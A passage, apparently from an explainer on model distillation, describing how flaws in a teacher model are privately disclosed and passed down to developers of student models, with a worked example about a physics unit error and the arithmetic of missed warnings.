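3. It privately sends their developers a description of the flaw and a test for it. If attackers could exploit the flaw, the developers get time to fix it before the provider publishes the details.
4. Each developer tests its own model and reports whether it is affected, unaffected, still under investigation or fixed.
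5. Developers of affected models warn those who trained on their models in turn.

Suppose DeepSeek discovered that R1 gave the wrong unit in 2% of its physics solutions. Larkfield could search its 420,000 saved solutions for the error, test Heron on similar problems and retrain it on corrected examples if necessary. A flaw that was only in R1's weights might not affect Heron, which started from Qwen's weights. Larkfield would still have to test for it, because a student can inherit some traits through a teacher's answers.

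Missing declarations reduce how many developers a warning reaches, and the loss grows with each generation. Suppose every model has five students, so a teacher has 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 descendants over three generations. If developers declare four out of five links in each generation, a provider tracing the declared links finds only 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 descendants, or 54%. The provider should therefore also publish a general notice once it is safe to do so.

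Even a quick warning won't get every copy fixed. The host of an API model can replace it for all customers at once, but people who downloaded an open-weight model must install the corrected version themselves. A distiller that used false accounts may receive no private warning, and its customers will have no reason to connect a public notice about the teacher with the model they bought.
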